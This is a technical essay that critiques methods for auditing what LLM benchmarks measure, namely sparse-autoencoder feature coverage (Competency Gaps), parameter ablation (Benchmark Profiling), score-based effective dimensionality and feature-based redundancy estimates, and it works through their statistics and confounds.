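The football probably comes from Vectara. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) lists BBC News, CNN, Wikipedia and the Daily Mail among the sources of Vectara's articles. Two of these are British news outlets that often report on the Premier League. A model summarising a match report has to stick to the report but doesn't need to know anything about Manchester United, so high coverage of football doesn't mean that the suite tests knowledge of football.

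But the average counts all ten benchmarks equally, so a feature that is common in only one of them needs very high coverage there to reach the top ten. Coverage in Vectara can be that high. Bohacek and colleagues list coverage for several groups of features in each benchmark, and the highest value is 17.71 in Vectara and 1.97 in any other benchmark. Even if the feature at 17.71 were absent from the other nine benchmarks, it would average 1.77 over all ten. A feature absent from Vectara would need a coverage of 1.97 in all nine others to match that.

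Vectara's values may be so high because its articles are long. Their median length is about 217 words, according to Tamber and colleagues, whereas a WinoGrande item is a sentence or two. Length matters because average pooling lets the first token dominate short items. According to McGrath and colleagues, special tokens such as the one that marks the beginning of a text often have very large activations, and they expect the matching features to be large as well. A feature labelled as marking the start of a new conversation or topic is also in the top ten. If such a feature has a value of 100 on the first token and zero afterwards, it averages 10 in a question of 10 tokens. A feature for the item's subject that averages 1 per token then has 1/11, or 9%, of the total activation. In an article of 300 tokens, the marker averages only 0.33 and the subject has 75%. Since coverage depends on a feature's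 share, the subject's coverage is about eight times as high in the article.

The way the dictionary divides up subjects could also raise football's rank. Suppose a suite contains equal amounts of football and algebra, and the dictionary has one feature for football and ten for algebra that share the activation equally. The football feature's coverage will then be ten times that of any algebra feature. An auditor could test these explanations by recomputing the ranking without Vectara, without the first token, or with related features added together.

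### When a missing feature is a real gap

No benchmark should cover everything, and a mathematics test doesn't need to activate a feature for cooking times. To find gaps that matter, Bohacek and colleagues listed the features missing from each benchmark, gave Gemini a description of the benchmark, and asked which of the missing features were critical to it. Gemini's answers included a feature for the need to assess evidence thoroughly and objectively for AGI Eval, and a feature for instructions on how someone should behave for Social IQA, which asks about everyday social situations.

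These apparently serious omissions may show only that the items don't mention something. A feature labelled as the need to assess evidence is probably active on text that urges people to assess evidence. But an exam question can require that skill without naming it, by presenting a weak argument and asking for its flaw, much as the socks problem requires division.

A feature's label can be misleading, as the results for the distilled DeepSeek model show. One feature missing from the entire suite is labeled "mathematical reasoning and trigonometry", although the suite includes MATH, whose competition problems contain plenty of both. Other features presumably responded to the mathematics. Bohacek and colleagues mention a known defect that could produce this result, called feature absorption, in the first version of the paper. A feature for a general subject fails to activate on some of its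 examples because a more specific feature activates instead. An auditor can catch such cases only by reading the items behind a feature, which the team's web application makes possible.

The gaps in SWE-Bench and MMLU are more convincing because people checked them against the benchmarks' contents. Both analyses used Qwen3-4B and a dictionary of transcoders, which are close relatives of sparse autoencoders. SWE-Bench tests whether a model can fix bugs in real software projects. Features for web development, data plots and code testing had high coverage, while those for compilation and computer security had some of the lowest. This fits the benchmark, whose twelve projects include a web framework and a plotting library but no compiler or security tool.

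Bohacek and colleagues looked for pairs of features that rarely occurred together in MMLU, the multiple-choice exam. One pair combined historical events with the Middle East, and another combined Cuba with invasions or military conflict. From these pairs they guessed that the exam might omit the Arab Spring and the Cuban Missile Crisis. They then searched the questions by keyword and read through them, and found nothing on either subject. A keyword search alone could have confirmed both gaps, but only if someone had already thought to look for them.

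The team also had Gemini judge whether each feature was relevant to each benchmark, meaning that activating it would plausibly help or hurt accuracy. Of the 45,199 labelled features in Llama's dictionary, the share judged relevant ranged from 4.9% for WinoGrande to 34.5% for Vectara, and was 11.2% for MATH. A benchmark could therefore miss 30% of all features without missing any relevant ones, so the overall percentage of missing features isn't enough to establish that a benchmark has a gap.

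Gemini's relevance judgements depended on the dictionary as well as the benchmark. For Natural Questions, it marked 30.7% of Llama's features as relevant but 53.1% of Gemma's. The order of the benchmarks was similar for both dictionaries, which Bohacek and colleagues take as a sign that relevance depends mainly on the benchmark. They report their main results for the full dictionary, because any filter would add its own bias. That precaution is sensible for the overall statistics, but identifying a benchmark gap requires a judgement about what the benchmark should cover, and here that judgement came from a language model given only a label and a short description.

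### Accuracy weighted by activation

To find model gaps, Bohacek and colleagues combine the activations with the benchmark's own scores. Let m(i) be the model's score on item *i*, from 0 for wrong to 1 for right. The score for a feature is the average of these item scores, weighted by how active the feature is on each item:

score(c) = Σᵢ m(i) s(c, i) / Σᵢ s(c, i)

Suppose a feature has an activation of 2 on an item that the model gets right and 1 on an item that it gets wrong. The feature's score is (1 × 2 + 0 × 1) / (2 + 1), or 2/3. If the model had got only the other item right, the score would be 1/3. A feature that is never active has no score. A feature's score for a suite is an average over only the benchmarks in which it is active, so if it is active in just one, its score comes from that benchmark alone.

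On this measure, Llama did best on features for programming loops, giving examples and promising to help. It did worst on features for politely rejecting requests, keeping professional boundaries, dates, cooking times, palindromes and the addition sign. Bohacek and colleagues point out that language models are known to have trouble with several of these. They also see a bias towards agreeableness, as Llama scored high on features about pleasing the user and low on those about turning the user down.

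The scores don't support that last conclusion. None of the ten benchmarks tests whether a model refuses requests. A low score for the polite rejection feature means that the model gave wrong answers to items on which that feature was active, and those items were questions about subjects such as mathematics, logic or social stereotypes. Bohacek and colleagues don't treat an active feature as proof of an ability, and by the same reasoning a low score for a refusal feature doesn't prove that Llama is bad at refusing.

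Item difficulty is a bigger problem. A feature that is active on hard items will get a low score even if it has nothing to do with why they are hard. For example, if the model gets every short item right and every long one wrong, and only the long items contain semicolons, a feature for semicolons will score 0. Bohacek and colleagues call this the hard-question confound and leave it for future work. It may explain some odd results for Qwen3-4B, whose worst features include punctuation on MMLU and prepositions on SWE-Bench, though prepositions are unlikely to be what stops a model from fixing software.

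The confound also affects comparisons across benchmarks. Llama got 42.7% of MATH right, so a feature that appears only in MATH will tend to score around 0.43, whatever it represents. One of Llama's weakest features is for differentiation notation, which probably appears mainly in MATH. Calculating the same weighted score for several other models and comparing the results with Llama's would partly address the problem. If all the models do equally badly on items with differentiation notation, the items are probably hard, but if only Llama does badly, it has a weakness of its own.

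The paper also leaves unclear how low a feature's average score must be to count as a model gap. It sets the same threshold as for missing features, about 0.007, so the model would have to fail almost every item on which the feature is active. Yet an appendix counts more than 8,000 model gaps for Llama and more than 10,000 for Gemma 2 2B, whose dictionary has only about 16,100 labelled features. Either thousands of these features are active on just a few items, or the count used a looser threshold. In both cases, developers can't use the label to decide what to fix, because it applies to most of the dictionary.

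### Reruns and removals

To see how stable the results are, Bohacek and colleagues repeated the analysis 100 times, each time leaving out a random 20% of the items in every benchmark. For Llama, the standard deviation was 0.014 for the scores and 0.025 for coverage. For Gemma, the values were 0.012 and 0.011.

These figures understate the uncertainty because the reruns had most of their items in common. For a simple average, dropping a fifth of the items at random produces about half the variation that writing a new benchmark of the same size would. Doubling Llama's figures gives about 0.03 and 0.05, which is still small. But a single figure for tens of thousands of features is weak evidence about the rare ones. A feature that is active on only one item in the suite would disappear in about 20 of the 100 reruns, and rare features are the most likely to appear on a list of gaps.

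These reruns also kept the dictionary and its labels fixed. In a separate comparison of the Llama and Gemma dictionaries, the team found similar themes but no exact match between individual features.

In another check, Bohacek and colleagues took the 100 features with the best scores and removed the 100 items most strongly associated with them. The median score over all features fell by 0.6% on average. Removing the items associated with the 100 worst features raised it by 1.3%. For Gemma, the fall was 0.8% and the rise was 0.5%. Each removal took out less than 1% of the test data. They interpret the predictable changes as a sign that the features carry meaningful information.

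Much of the effect would occur even if the features were meaningless. A feature gets a high score because the model answered its items correctly, so removing those items removes correct answers and lowers scores. The same would happen with 100 randomly chosen groups of items, ranked by accuracy. A better test would be to remove the same number of correct answers without regard to features and check whether the scores for related features fall by less.

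### Agreement with other methods

The appendices compare Competency Gaps with several other ways of finding weaknesses. One of these, AutoDetect, uses three language-model agents. The first divides a task into skills, the second writes increasingly targeted questions, and the third marks the answers. AutoDetect found weaknesses in 43 of its 116 categories, which cover mathematics, coding and following instructions. Gemini matched each category to a set of features, and for Llama the feature method identified 42 of those 43 categories, or 98%.

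This agreement means very little, because the feature method flagged 115 of the 116 categories, including 73 that AutoDetect did not. Someone who picked 115 categories at random would expect to include 42.6 of AutoDetect's 43. For Gemma, the method flagged all 116, and it also flagged all 11 categories in the comparison with garak, the tool for finding security weaknesses. Bohacek and colleagues describe the extra categories as gaps that the other tools missed, but the numbers fit equally well with a method that finds a gap almost everywhere. A category seems to count as a gap even when only some of its features are gaps. If about 62% of Gemma's features are gaps, five features picked at random will include at least one gap 99% of the time.

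The comparison with Arena-Hard-Auto concerns benchmark gaps. That system has a language model judge whether each item shows seven qualities, including problem-solving and creativity. Gemini again matched features to the qualities. In four of the benchmarks, creativity had the lowest rating from the judge and the highest average coverage among the features:

| Benchmark | Items judged to need problem-solving | Coverage of problem-solving features | Items judged to need creativity | Coverage of creativity features |
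|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 99% | 0.03 | 0% | 0.06 |
| BBQ | 78% | 0.02 | 1% | 0.22 |
| Social IQA | 89% | 0.01 | 15% | 0.04 |
| Vectara | 99% | 0.38 | 1% | 0.98 |

The pattern isn't universal. In MATH, for example, problem-solving features had slightly higher coverage than creativity features. But a method that finds more creativity than problem-solving in GSM8K's grade-school mathematics is not measuring what the items require, possibly because features matched to creativity are active on stories and most GSM8K items are written as brief stories. The judge had to decide whether an item requires a creative solution. Neither method is authoritative, but for GSM8K the judge is clearly closer to the benchmark's purpose.

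EvalTree is the most interesting rival because it uses outside embeddings but avoids some of the complaints about them. A language model first describes the skill each item requires. EvalTree then embeds the descriptions, clusters them into a tree of broader and narrower skills, and calculates the tested model's accuracy in each branch, with a confidence interval. Because EvalTree compares descriptions of skills, it could put the thread and socks problems in the same branch even if their stories had nothing in common.

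For the distilled DeepSeek model on MATH, EvalTree found weaknesses in Vieta's formulas (which relate a polynomial's roots to its coefficients), vector and matrix operations, and systems of linear equations. The worst features in the Competency Gaps analysis of the same model were for boxed numerical answers, multi-digit numbers and C# code with curly braces. Bohacek and colleagues consider the results complementary, with EvalTree identifying broad skills and the features giving finer details that apply to any benchmark. The comparison is imperfect because the features came from the whole suite rather than MATH alone. Still, a teacher could write a lesson from EvalTree's list, while the list of features may partly describe what hard items look like on the page. But EvalTree relies on another language model to describe the skills an item needs, and the tested model may solve the item in some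 other way.

The features were more useful when the team followed one up with an experiment. A feature for foreign languages and names had a low score in Qwen3-4B, so they wrote a logic problem about two people and gave the model two versions. The model was right in 8 out of 10 runs when the people were unnamed, but in only 3 out of 10 when they were called Omar and Mahmoud. Bohacek and colleagues regard this as direct evidence of a weakness with foreign names. The result is promising, but it comes from one problem, and a gap at least that large would arise about 7% of the time even if the names made no difference. They also compared foreign names only with no names, so a third version, about Tom and James, would show whether the model has trouble with foreign names or with names in general.

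## The case for relying on scores and interventions

Bohacek and colleagues found the best evidence of a weakness in Qwen3-4B by changing the logic problem about Omar and Mahmoud and checking whether the model's answers changed. Some researchers think only this kind of evidence can show what a benchmark tests, because an item can mention a topic, and a feature for that topic can be active, without affecting the answer. To find out what answering an item depends on, they compare scores across many models, or damage one model and see what it starts to get wrong.

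### Present but not needed

The clearest example of information that a network holds but that isn't needed for its task comes from very small networks. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained two-layer networks on strings of nested brackets such as ([{}]). At each closing bracket, the network has to find the most recent bracket that is still open. The researchers could estimate from the activations how deeply nested each position was, with a correlation of 0.67 between estimated and true depth. Erasing that information did not reduce accuracy. But blocking the network from looking back at the matching opening bracket reduced accuracy on widely separated pairs by 97 percentage points. Blocking a random link instead lowered it by about 1 point.

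An auditor who recorded only what the activations contain would report that this task exercises depth perception. That might be partly right, because further experiments suggested that the network uses the depth information to determine where to look. The effect of erasing information can depend on where in the network the researcher erases it.

Similar gaps appear in language models. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) found that how well a property could be read from BERT did not correlate with how much the property mattered to BERT's predictions. In one experiment in *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a simple classifier used a model's final activations to pick the correct answer for 74% of the questions the model had got wrong.

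Another problem is that a sparse-autoencoder feature can be active when the ability in its label isn't involved. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) collected features that were much more active on reasoning than on other text. They then inserted a few of the words most associated with each feature into text that contained no reasoning. Across 22 set-ups, this activated between 45% and 90% of the features. A feature labelled "reasoning" may therefore respond mainly to words like "wait" or "but".

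### How Benchmark Profiling works

*Benchmark Profiling* (Kim, Shim and colleagues, 2025) tests directly whether a benchmark requires a given ability. The researchers drew on theories of human intelligence to choose ten abilities: analogical, commonsense and causal, deductive, inductive, quantitative, spatial and temporal reasoning, plus recall of a passage, recall of stored knowledge, and understanding of relations between entities. A language model, o4-mini, wrote 2,000 four-option questions for each ability.

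The next step is to find the parameters that matter for each ability. Parameters are the numbers that a model learns in training. Let *L* be the model's error on the questions for ability *a*. The importance of parameter θⱼ is

Iⱼ = |∂L/∂θⱼ · θⱼ|

The gradient, ∂L/∂θⱼ, is the rate at which the error changes as the parameter changes. Multiplying it by the parameter's value gives a rough estimate of how much the error would change if someone set the parameter to zero. A parameter of 0.5 with a gradient of −0.2 has an importance of 0.1. Because the formula drops the sign, a parameter that makes the answers worse can count as important too.

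Kim and colleagues rank the parameters in the model's MLP blocks, which process each token separately, and set the top 1.024% to zero. They leave the attention blocks, which move information between tokens, intact. Doing this once for each ability produces ten damaged models, which then take the benchmarks. The Ability Impact Score is the share of the model's advantage over guessing that the damage removes:

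AIS = (accuracy before − accuracy after) / (accuracy before − chance)

If accuracy on a four-option test falls from 0.80 to 0.60, the score is 0.20 / 0.55, or 0.36. A score of 0 means the damage made no difference, and a negative score means the damaged model did better.

### What the profiles contain

The main results are for Llama 3.1 8B on ten benchmarks. The ability in a benchmark's name is rarely the one with the highest score:

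| Benchmark | Highest-scoring ability | Ability closest to the benchmark's purpose |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Knowledge recall, 0.091 | Quantitative reasoning, 0.060 |
| CommonsenseQA | Inductive reasoning, 0.064 | Commonsense and causal reasoning, 0.026 |
| LogiQA | Temporal and commonsense reasoning, both 0.033 | Deductive reasoning, 0.019 |
| HellaSwag | Inductive reasoning, 0.041 | Commonsense and causal reasoning, 0.034 |
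| BIG-Bench Logical Deduction | Quantitative reasoning, 0.069 | Deductive reasoning, 0.068 |

On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, understanding of relations ranked second at 0.087, and quantitative reasoning tied for sixth with spatial reasoning. The two coding benchmarks had some of the highest scores, up to 0.33 for understanding of relations on HumanEval. Kim and colleagues conclude that most benchmarks draw on several abilities, and that labels such as "math" don't fully describe what the benchmarks measure.

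The finding about GSM8K rests on a small difference. The undamaged model got 77.3% of the problems right, and the model without its "quantitative" parameters still got 74.2%. If the scores are proportional to lost accuracy, the model without its "knowledge" parameters got about 72.5%. The two damaged models therefore differ by about 1.7 percentage points, or 22 of the test's 1,319 questions, while the standard error of each accuracy is about 1.2 points.

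The published scores also don't match the published accuracies. GSM8K has a chance level of 0, so a fall from 0.773 to 0.742 should give a score of 0.04, but the profile has 0.06. On NQ-Open, a test of factual knowledge, removing passage recall lowered accuracy from 0.179 to 0.120, which should give a score of 0.33, but the profile has 0.09. The order of abilities within one benchmark may still be correct, but comparisons between benchmarks are unreliable.

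Five scores are negative. Removing knowledge recall, understanding of relations or quantitative reasoning improved LogiQA, and removing temporal reasoning or understanding of relations improved WinoGrande. Kim and colleagues suggest that outside knowledge leads the model to plausible wrong answers. They put the gains on LogiQA at one to two percentage points, but its lowest score, −0.0098, corresponds to a gain of at most 0.0098 × 0.75, or about 0.7 points. By the same reasoning, the gains on WinoGrande are below 0.1 points. Chance could easily produce effects this small.

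### Checks on the questions and the models

Ten volunteers, mostly postgraduates and early-career researchers, checked the generated questions. Each read 50 questions and chose which of the ten abilities best described each one. They picked the intended ability 92.2% of the time, with a low of 74% for one ability. People can therefore recognise what the questions are meant to test. This doesn't show that the selected parameters serve only that ability, because answering a question about spatial layout also requires reading English and choosing an option.

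Kim and colleagues also checked whether the damage was too broad. When they removed the top parameters from all parts of the model, including attention, accuracy on GSM8K fell to about 10% and the text became repetitive nonsense. When they removed them only from the MLP blocks, the model stayed fluent. In one problem, an office worker walks for five minutes of every working hour, eight hours a day, five days a week. The model explained its steps clearly but calculated that she walks for 12,000 minutes a week instead of 200.

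To see whether the profiles generalise, the team repeated the analysis on Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. They rescaled each benchmark's ten scores to run from 0 to 1 and compared two models' profiles, *p* and *q*, with

similarity = 1 − ½ [D(p‖m) + D(q‖m)]

where *m* is the average of *p* and *q*, and *D* measures how far one distribution is from another. The similarities ranged from 0.53 to 0.89 and averaged 0.64. Kim and colleagues interpret values above 0.5 as broad agreement.

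But two profiles can have a similarity above 0.5 even if they rank the abilities in exactly opposite order. Suppose one model's rescaled scores rise in even steps from 0 for the first ability to 1 for the tenth, and another model's fall in even steps from 1 to 0. If we divide each profile by its total and use base-2 logarithms, so that the measure runs from 0 to 1, their similarity is also 0.64. The reported average is therefore no evidence that the three models share a profile. Rank correlations between their profiles would be more informative.

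### Damage to shared machinery

Kim and colleagues don't report what happens when they zero the same number of randomly chosen parameters, which is the most important missing comparison. Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026), in *Decodable But Not Detachable*, ran a similar control on three small models. Switching off a random 2% of the neurons in the MLP blocks changed accuracy on GSM8K by +5, −8 and −7 percentage points. These figures are noisy and come from a different kind of damage, but Kim and colleagues' effects on GSM8K are only about 2 to 5 points.

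Damage that hurts an ability more than random damage does may still affect parts of the model that many abilities share. Christ, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Math Neurosurgery*, removed the parameters most important for mathematics from five models. Mathematical performance collapsed, but so did reading comprehension and general knowledge. When they spared any parameter that was also important for a non-mathematical task, mathematics still collapsed, while the other tasks suffered about as much as they did from random pruning.

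Benchmark Profiling has no such filter. If each of its ten selections includes some general-purpose parameters, every benchmark will seem to depend on nearly every ability, which is roughly what Kim and colleagues found. But adding a filter would change what the method measures. A model needs to read English to solve GSM8K, and a method that leaves the parameters for reading intact measures only what is distinctive about mathematics.

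The best evidence that damage can be specific to one domain comes from Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*. They studied six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks in four domains: language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. For each task, they wrote pairs of nearly identical problems with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16, and estimated which neurons accounted for the difference. They set the top 0.1% of neurons to the values they take on the other problem in the pair. Accuracy on other tasks in the same domain fell by 25.9% on average, but by only 2.5% in other domains.

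This supports the method for broad domains but not for Kim and colleagues' finer list. Han and colleagues grouped arithmetic, logic and code into one domain, formal reasoning, and damage from one of these tasks lowered accuracy on the others by 32%. Quantitative and deductive reasoning may therefore overlap too much for this kind of damage to separate them.

Armstrong and colleagues found even less separation between school subjects. They could use the activations to identify which of four subject groups a question came from with more than 85% accuracy. But none of the 939,008 neurons they examined had more than 60% of its activity in one group, and removing a group's neurons harmed performance on that group at most 2.4 times as much as on the others. English, Spanish, Chinese and code did have separate neurons. Removing those for code lowered accuracy on GSM8K by 16 to 24 points more than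 random damage did, although GSM8K contains no code. The more likely explanation is that arithmetic and code use some of the same parts of the model, as Han and colleagues' results suggest, but the Ability Impact Score would count GSM8K as partly a coding test. Overlap also appears at other scales. *Decomposing the Basic Abilities of Large Language Models* (2026) reports neurons that are active in 15 different tasks, and *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) found heavy overlap between the components behind different language deficits.

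A damaged model can also lose points on a benchmark when it still has the ability being tested. In *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026), suppressing features associated with reasoning made the model almost stop putting its final answer in a box. A scoring program that looks for the box would mark a correct answer wrong if it was unboxed.

The damage from deleting a feature can also understate how much a model needs the information that feature carries. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* that deleting features that respond to a single word usually made the model less likely to produce that word. But with one family of dictionaries, the word returned to near its former rank 96–98% of the time, apparently because other features carried the same information. An auditor who deleted only one feature might wrongly conclude that the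 model didn't need the information.

Another problem is that the ten abilities were chosen in advance and don't include programming, so a benchmark that depends on programming can only appear as a mixture of the other abilities. Kim and colleagues take the high scores on coding benchmarks as a sign that coding requires broad skills. The scores may instead reflect how fragile code is, since one wrong symbol can make a whole program fail.

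### Counting independent signals in scores

Comparing the scores of many models avoids both the damage and the fixed list, and it works for closed models too. Sha and Zhao (2026), in *BenchScope*, use scores to estimate how many independent signals a set of benchmarks provides. They put the scores in a matrix with one row per benchmark and one column per model, and subtract each row's average. A standard technique, singular value decomposition, then splits the remaining variation into components, which are patterns of models doing better or worse than average. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the components' shares of the variation, the effective dimensionality is

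ED = 1 / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

ED is 1 if one component explains all the variance and 6 if six components explain equal shares of it. For two benchmarks with equally spread scores and a correlation of *r*, the shares are (1 + r)/2 and (1 − r)/2, so ED is 2 / (1 + r²). ED is therefore 2 if the benchmarks are uncorrelated and about 1.04 if their correlation is 0.96.

Sha and Zhao applied this to the Open LLM Leaderboard, which had scores for 4,576 models on six benchmarks: IFEval, BBH, MATH, GPQA, MuSR and MMLU-Pro. The first component explains 75.6% of the variation. That alone limits ED to at most 1 / 0.756², or 1.75, and the remaining components lower it to 1.66. Most of the six scores therefore add little information about how these models differ beyond what the others provide. BBH, a set of reasoning tasks, and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, have a rank correlation of 0.96. Dropping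 MMLU-Pro changes ED by less than 0.02, while dropping IFEval, which tests whether models follow instructions, changes it by 0.30.

The topics of the items predicted these signals poorly. MMLU-Pro covers 14 subjects, but its subject scores have an ED of only 1.1. Sha and Zhao tested the effect of topic directly on BigCodeBench, a coding benchmark. A sample of 100 tasks that all used one software library had an ED of about 18, and a sample spread over seven libraries had an ED of about 19. An embedding map would probably show the second sample as more diverse, but that sample distinguished the models hardly any better. Both values are too high in absolute terms, because ED overestimates the number of signals in pass-or-fail data. The full benchmark has an ED of 29, but only about eight components exceed what chance would produce, and only one or two reappear reliably when the models are split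 in half.

The number of signals also depends on which models are compared. Across seven subsets of the leaderboard's models, ED for the same six benchmarks ranged from 1.49 to 2.20. When Sha and Zhao ranked the models by overall score and examined 500 at a time, ED fell from 2.65 among the weakest models to 1.40 among fairly strong ones, then rose to 2.52 among the strongest.

The correlation between two benchmarks can even change sign depending on which models are included. MATH and MuSR, a test of reasoning about long stories, correlate at about +0.5 across all 4,576 models but at −0.64 across a selection of 188 well-known ones. Sha and Zhao attribute most of the reversal to a different mix of model sizes. But the correlations are still +0.32 and −0.63 after they adjust for size, so something else about the selection must matter.

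Different abilities can also be highly correlated because they rise together. Among children aged 5 to 15, height and vocabulary are strongly correlated because both increase with age, but measuring height is no substitute for testing vocabulary. Greater model size can similarly raise several abilities at once. Sha and Zhao describe MMLU-Pro's 14 subjects as measuring a single ability, but they acknowledge that two items with matching scores may test different abilities that current models happen to gain together.

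Kearns similarly criticizes statistical models that extract abilities from leaderboard scores, because their main factor is often a stand-in for LLM size. In his alternative, size influences abilities, and abilities influence scores with some measurement error. On Open LLM Leaderboard data, this removed the dominant factor. It also predicted scores on benchmarks left out of the fitting better than an approach based on scaling laws, which relate performance to size.

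### Replies from the other two views

Comparing texts can show what a benchmark covers, but it can't establish that a model needs what the text mentions. For judging coverage, texts have the advantage that they don't change when someone releases a model. If a developer trained several models on physics but not history, MMLU-Pro's subject scores would diverge and its ED would rise, although every question stayed the same. Anyone who read the questions would already have known that the exam covered both subjects.

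Researchers who study features can answer that an intervention shows which part of a model matters, but not what information that part carries. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) gives examples from image models that count objects. Some late activations contained the count but had no effect on the answer. Swapping some earlier activations changed the answer, although the count was hard to read from them. The paper concludes that researchers need to ask both what information is present and what the model uses.

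Features can also suggest what to test. Benchmark Profiling can find a dependence on an ability only if someone has already listed that ability. A list of ten broad abilities is unlikely to include foreign names, which Bohacek and colleagues tested because a feature pointed to them.

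## Do overlapping features mean redundant test items?

*Qwen-Scope* uses features to predict how far a developer could shrink a benchmark without changing how it ranks models. A developer can measure this directly from scores, but only after running every model on every item, which takes 260,000 runs for 26 models and 10,000 items. Recording features takes one pass of the items through a single model. If features could stand in for scores, a developer could estimate how redundant a new benchmark is before testing any model on it.

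The Qwen team therefore defines redundancy in two ways, from scores and from features, and checks whether both definitions rank benchmarks in the same order.

### Redundancy in scores

The score-based measure uses Kendall's τ, which compares two rankings of the same models. It takes the number of pairs of models that both rankings put in the same order, subtracts the number they put in opposite orders, and divides by the total number of pairs. Identical rankings give 1 and reversed rankings give −1. If there are no ties, a τ of 0.8 means 90% of the pairs are in the same order in both rankings.

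For each subset size *n*, the team averages τ between the ranking from *n* random items and the ranking from the whole benchmark. Performance redundancy is the average of these values over all sizes, from one item to all *N*:

R = (τ₁ + τ₂ + … + τ_N) / N

In one example, three models score 4, 2 and 0 on the four items of toy benchmark A from the first section. A single random item always puts the best model above the worst, but the middle model ties with one of them. If a tie counts as zero, τ₁ is 0.67. Two random items separate all three models in four of the six possible draws, so τ₂ is 0.89. Three or four items always separate them, so τ₃ and τ₄ are both 1. The performance redundancy is (0.67 + 0.89 + 1 + 1) / 4, or 0.89, so most of the items are interchangeable for ranking these models.

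### Redundancy in features

The feature-based measure uses footprints instead of rankings, taking each item's footprint at its last token. The team calculates cₙ, the share of the benchmark's footprint that *n* random items cover on average. If cₙ rises quickly and then flattens, later items mostly activate features that earlier items already activated.

In toy benchmark A, three items activate features 1 and 2, and a fourth activates features 1 and 3. Any single item activates two of the three features, so c₁ is 0.667. Half of the pairs include the fourth item and activate all three features, while the other half activate only two, so the average, c₂, is 0.833. In toy benchmark B, each item activates two features that no other item activates, so the curve rises in equal steps.

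| | c₁ | c₂ | c₃ | c₄ | Footprint | Feature redundancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark A | 0.667 | 0.833 | 0.917 | 1 | 3 | 1.14 |
| Benchmark B | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 8 | 0.31 |

The average of the curve isn't enough for the Qwen team's purpose. Two benchmarks of equal size whose curves both climb in equal steps would have the same average even if one reached 1,000 features and the other 2,000. The team wants the second to count as less redundant, so it multiplies the average by the number of items per feature, N / |F(D)|, where |F(D)| is the size of the footprint. The *N* cancels out, which leaves

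R̂ = (c₁ + c₂ + … + c_N) / |F(D)|

For A, this is 3.417 / 3, or 1.14. For B, it is 2.5 / 8, or 0.31.

The two measures can give opposite results. If the three models all score 4 on B, as in the first section, there is no ranking to preserve, so deleting every item would lose nothing about how they compare. But B's feature redundancy is low, and for such benchmarks the team advises keeping as many items as possible and perhaps collecting more.

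Feature redundancy also has no natural unit, so at best it can be used to rank benchmarks. A developer can't use a value of 1.14 to decide whether to keep two items or three.

### A correlation of 0.85

To test this, the team used 26 checkpoints, which are copies of models saved during pretraining. They differed in how long they had trained and in their mix of training data. The 17 benchmarks covered general knowledge, mathematics, coding, several languages and reasoning from information in the prompt. The Spearman correlation between the two measures, which compares only how they rank the benchmarks, was about 0.85.

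That is a strong correlation, but both measures also tend to rise with the number of items. Imagine a source of questions in which the number of features reached grows with the square root of the number of questions. Imagine also that τ rises steadily to 1 over the first 100 random items and then stays there. Three benchmarks drawn from this source would look like this:

| Items | Footprint | Average of cₙ | Feature redundancy | Performance redundancy |
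|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,000 | 0.67 | 0.07 | 0.51 |
| 400 | 2,000 | 0.67 | 0.13 | 0.88 |
| 1,600 | 4,000 | 0.67 | 0.27 | 0.97 |

Both measures rank the largest of the three benchmarks as the most redundant, even though the questions in all three are equally varied. The average of cₙ stays the same, so in this example the effect of size on feature redundancy comes entirely from multiplying by the number of items per feature.

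The measures are right in the sense that a developer with 1,600 questions from this source could throw away a larger share of them than a developer with 100. But a simple count of the items would have given the same order without an autoencoder, so feature redundancy should be judged by how much better it predicts performance redundancy than the item count does.

*Qwen-Scope* gives two examples in which size doesn't explain redundancy. GSM8K has 1,319 items and scores higher on both measures than MMLU-Redux, which has 3,000. SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions, has 26,529 items and relatively low redundancy. These examples show that content matters, but not how much, because size could still explain most of the redundancy ranking. If the largest of 17 benchmarks were the least redundant and the other 16 increased in redundancy exactly with size, the Spearman correlation between size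 and redundancy would still be 0.67.

The usual way to remove the influence of a third quantity is a partial correlation. If both redundancy measures had the same correlation *a* with size, the correlation left after accounting for size would be

(0.85 − a²) / (1 − a²)

With an *a* of 0.5, this is 0.80, so the result would hardly change. It falls to 0.71 with an *a* of 0.7 and to 0.21 with an *a* of 0.9. The team doesn't report a correlation adjusted for size, although it uses a partial correlation for a different purpose later in the same analysis.

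Comparing two of its benchmarks, MMLU and MMLU-Redux, would be a simpler check. MMLU-Redux is a sample of MMLU questions with rechecked answers, so the two should have about the same variety, and any large difference in redundancy would mostly reflect size. MMLU-Pro and the multilingual MMMLU are also derived from MMLU, so the 17 benchmarks amount to fewer than 17 independent cases.

Performance redundancy also depends on the models. If all 26 checkpoints were equally good, luck would determine their ranking, and the measure would be about 0.5 for any large benchmark. If they differed enormously, a few items would be enough to rank them, and the measure would approach 1. Checkpoints from early and late in training can differ a great deal, and more on some benchmarks than on others. GSM8K may look redundant partly because training raises scores on it so much that a few items would separate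 the checkpoints even if the items had little in common. It could look much less redundant for ten strong models that all score between 95% and 97%.

### Overlap between two benchmarks

The Qwen team also compares the footprints of different benchmarks. The overlap of one benchmark with another is the share of its features that the other also activates:

overlap(D₁, D₂) = |F(D₁) ∩ F(D₂)| / |F(D₁)|

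MATH, the set of competition problems, activates 63% of the features that GSM8K activates, while GSM8K activates only 10% of those that MATH activates. Both percentages refer to the same shared features, so MATH must activate about 6.3 times as many features as GSM8K (0.63 / 0.10).

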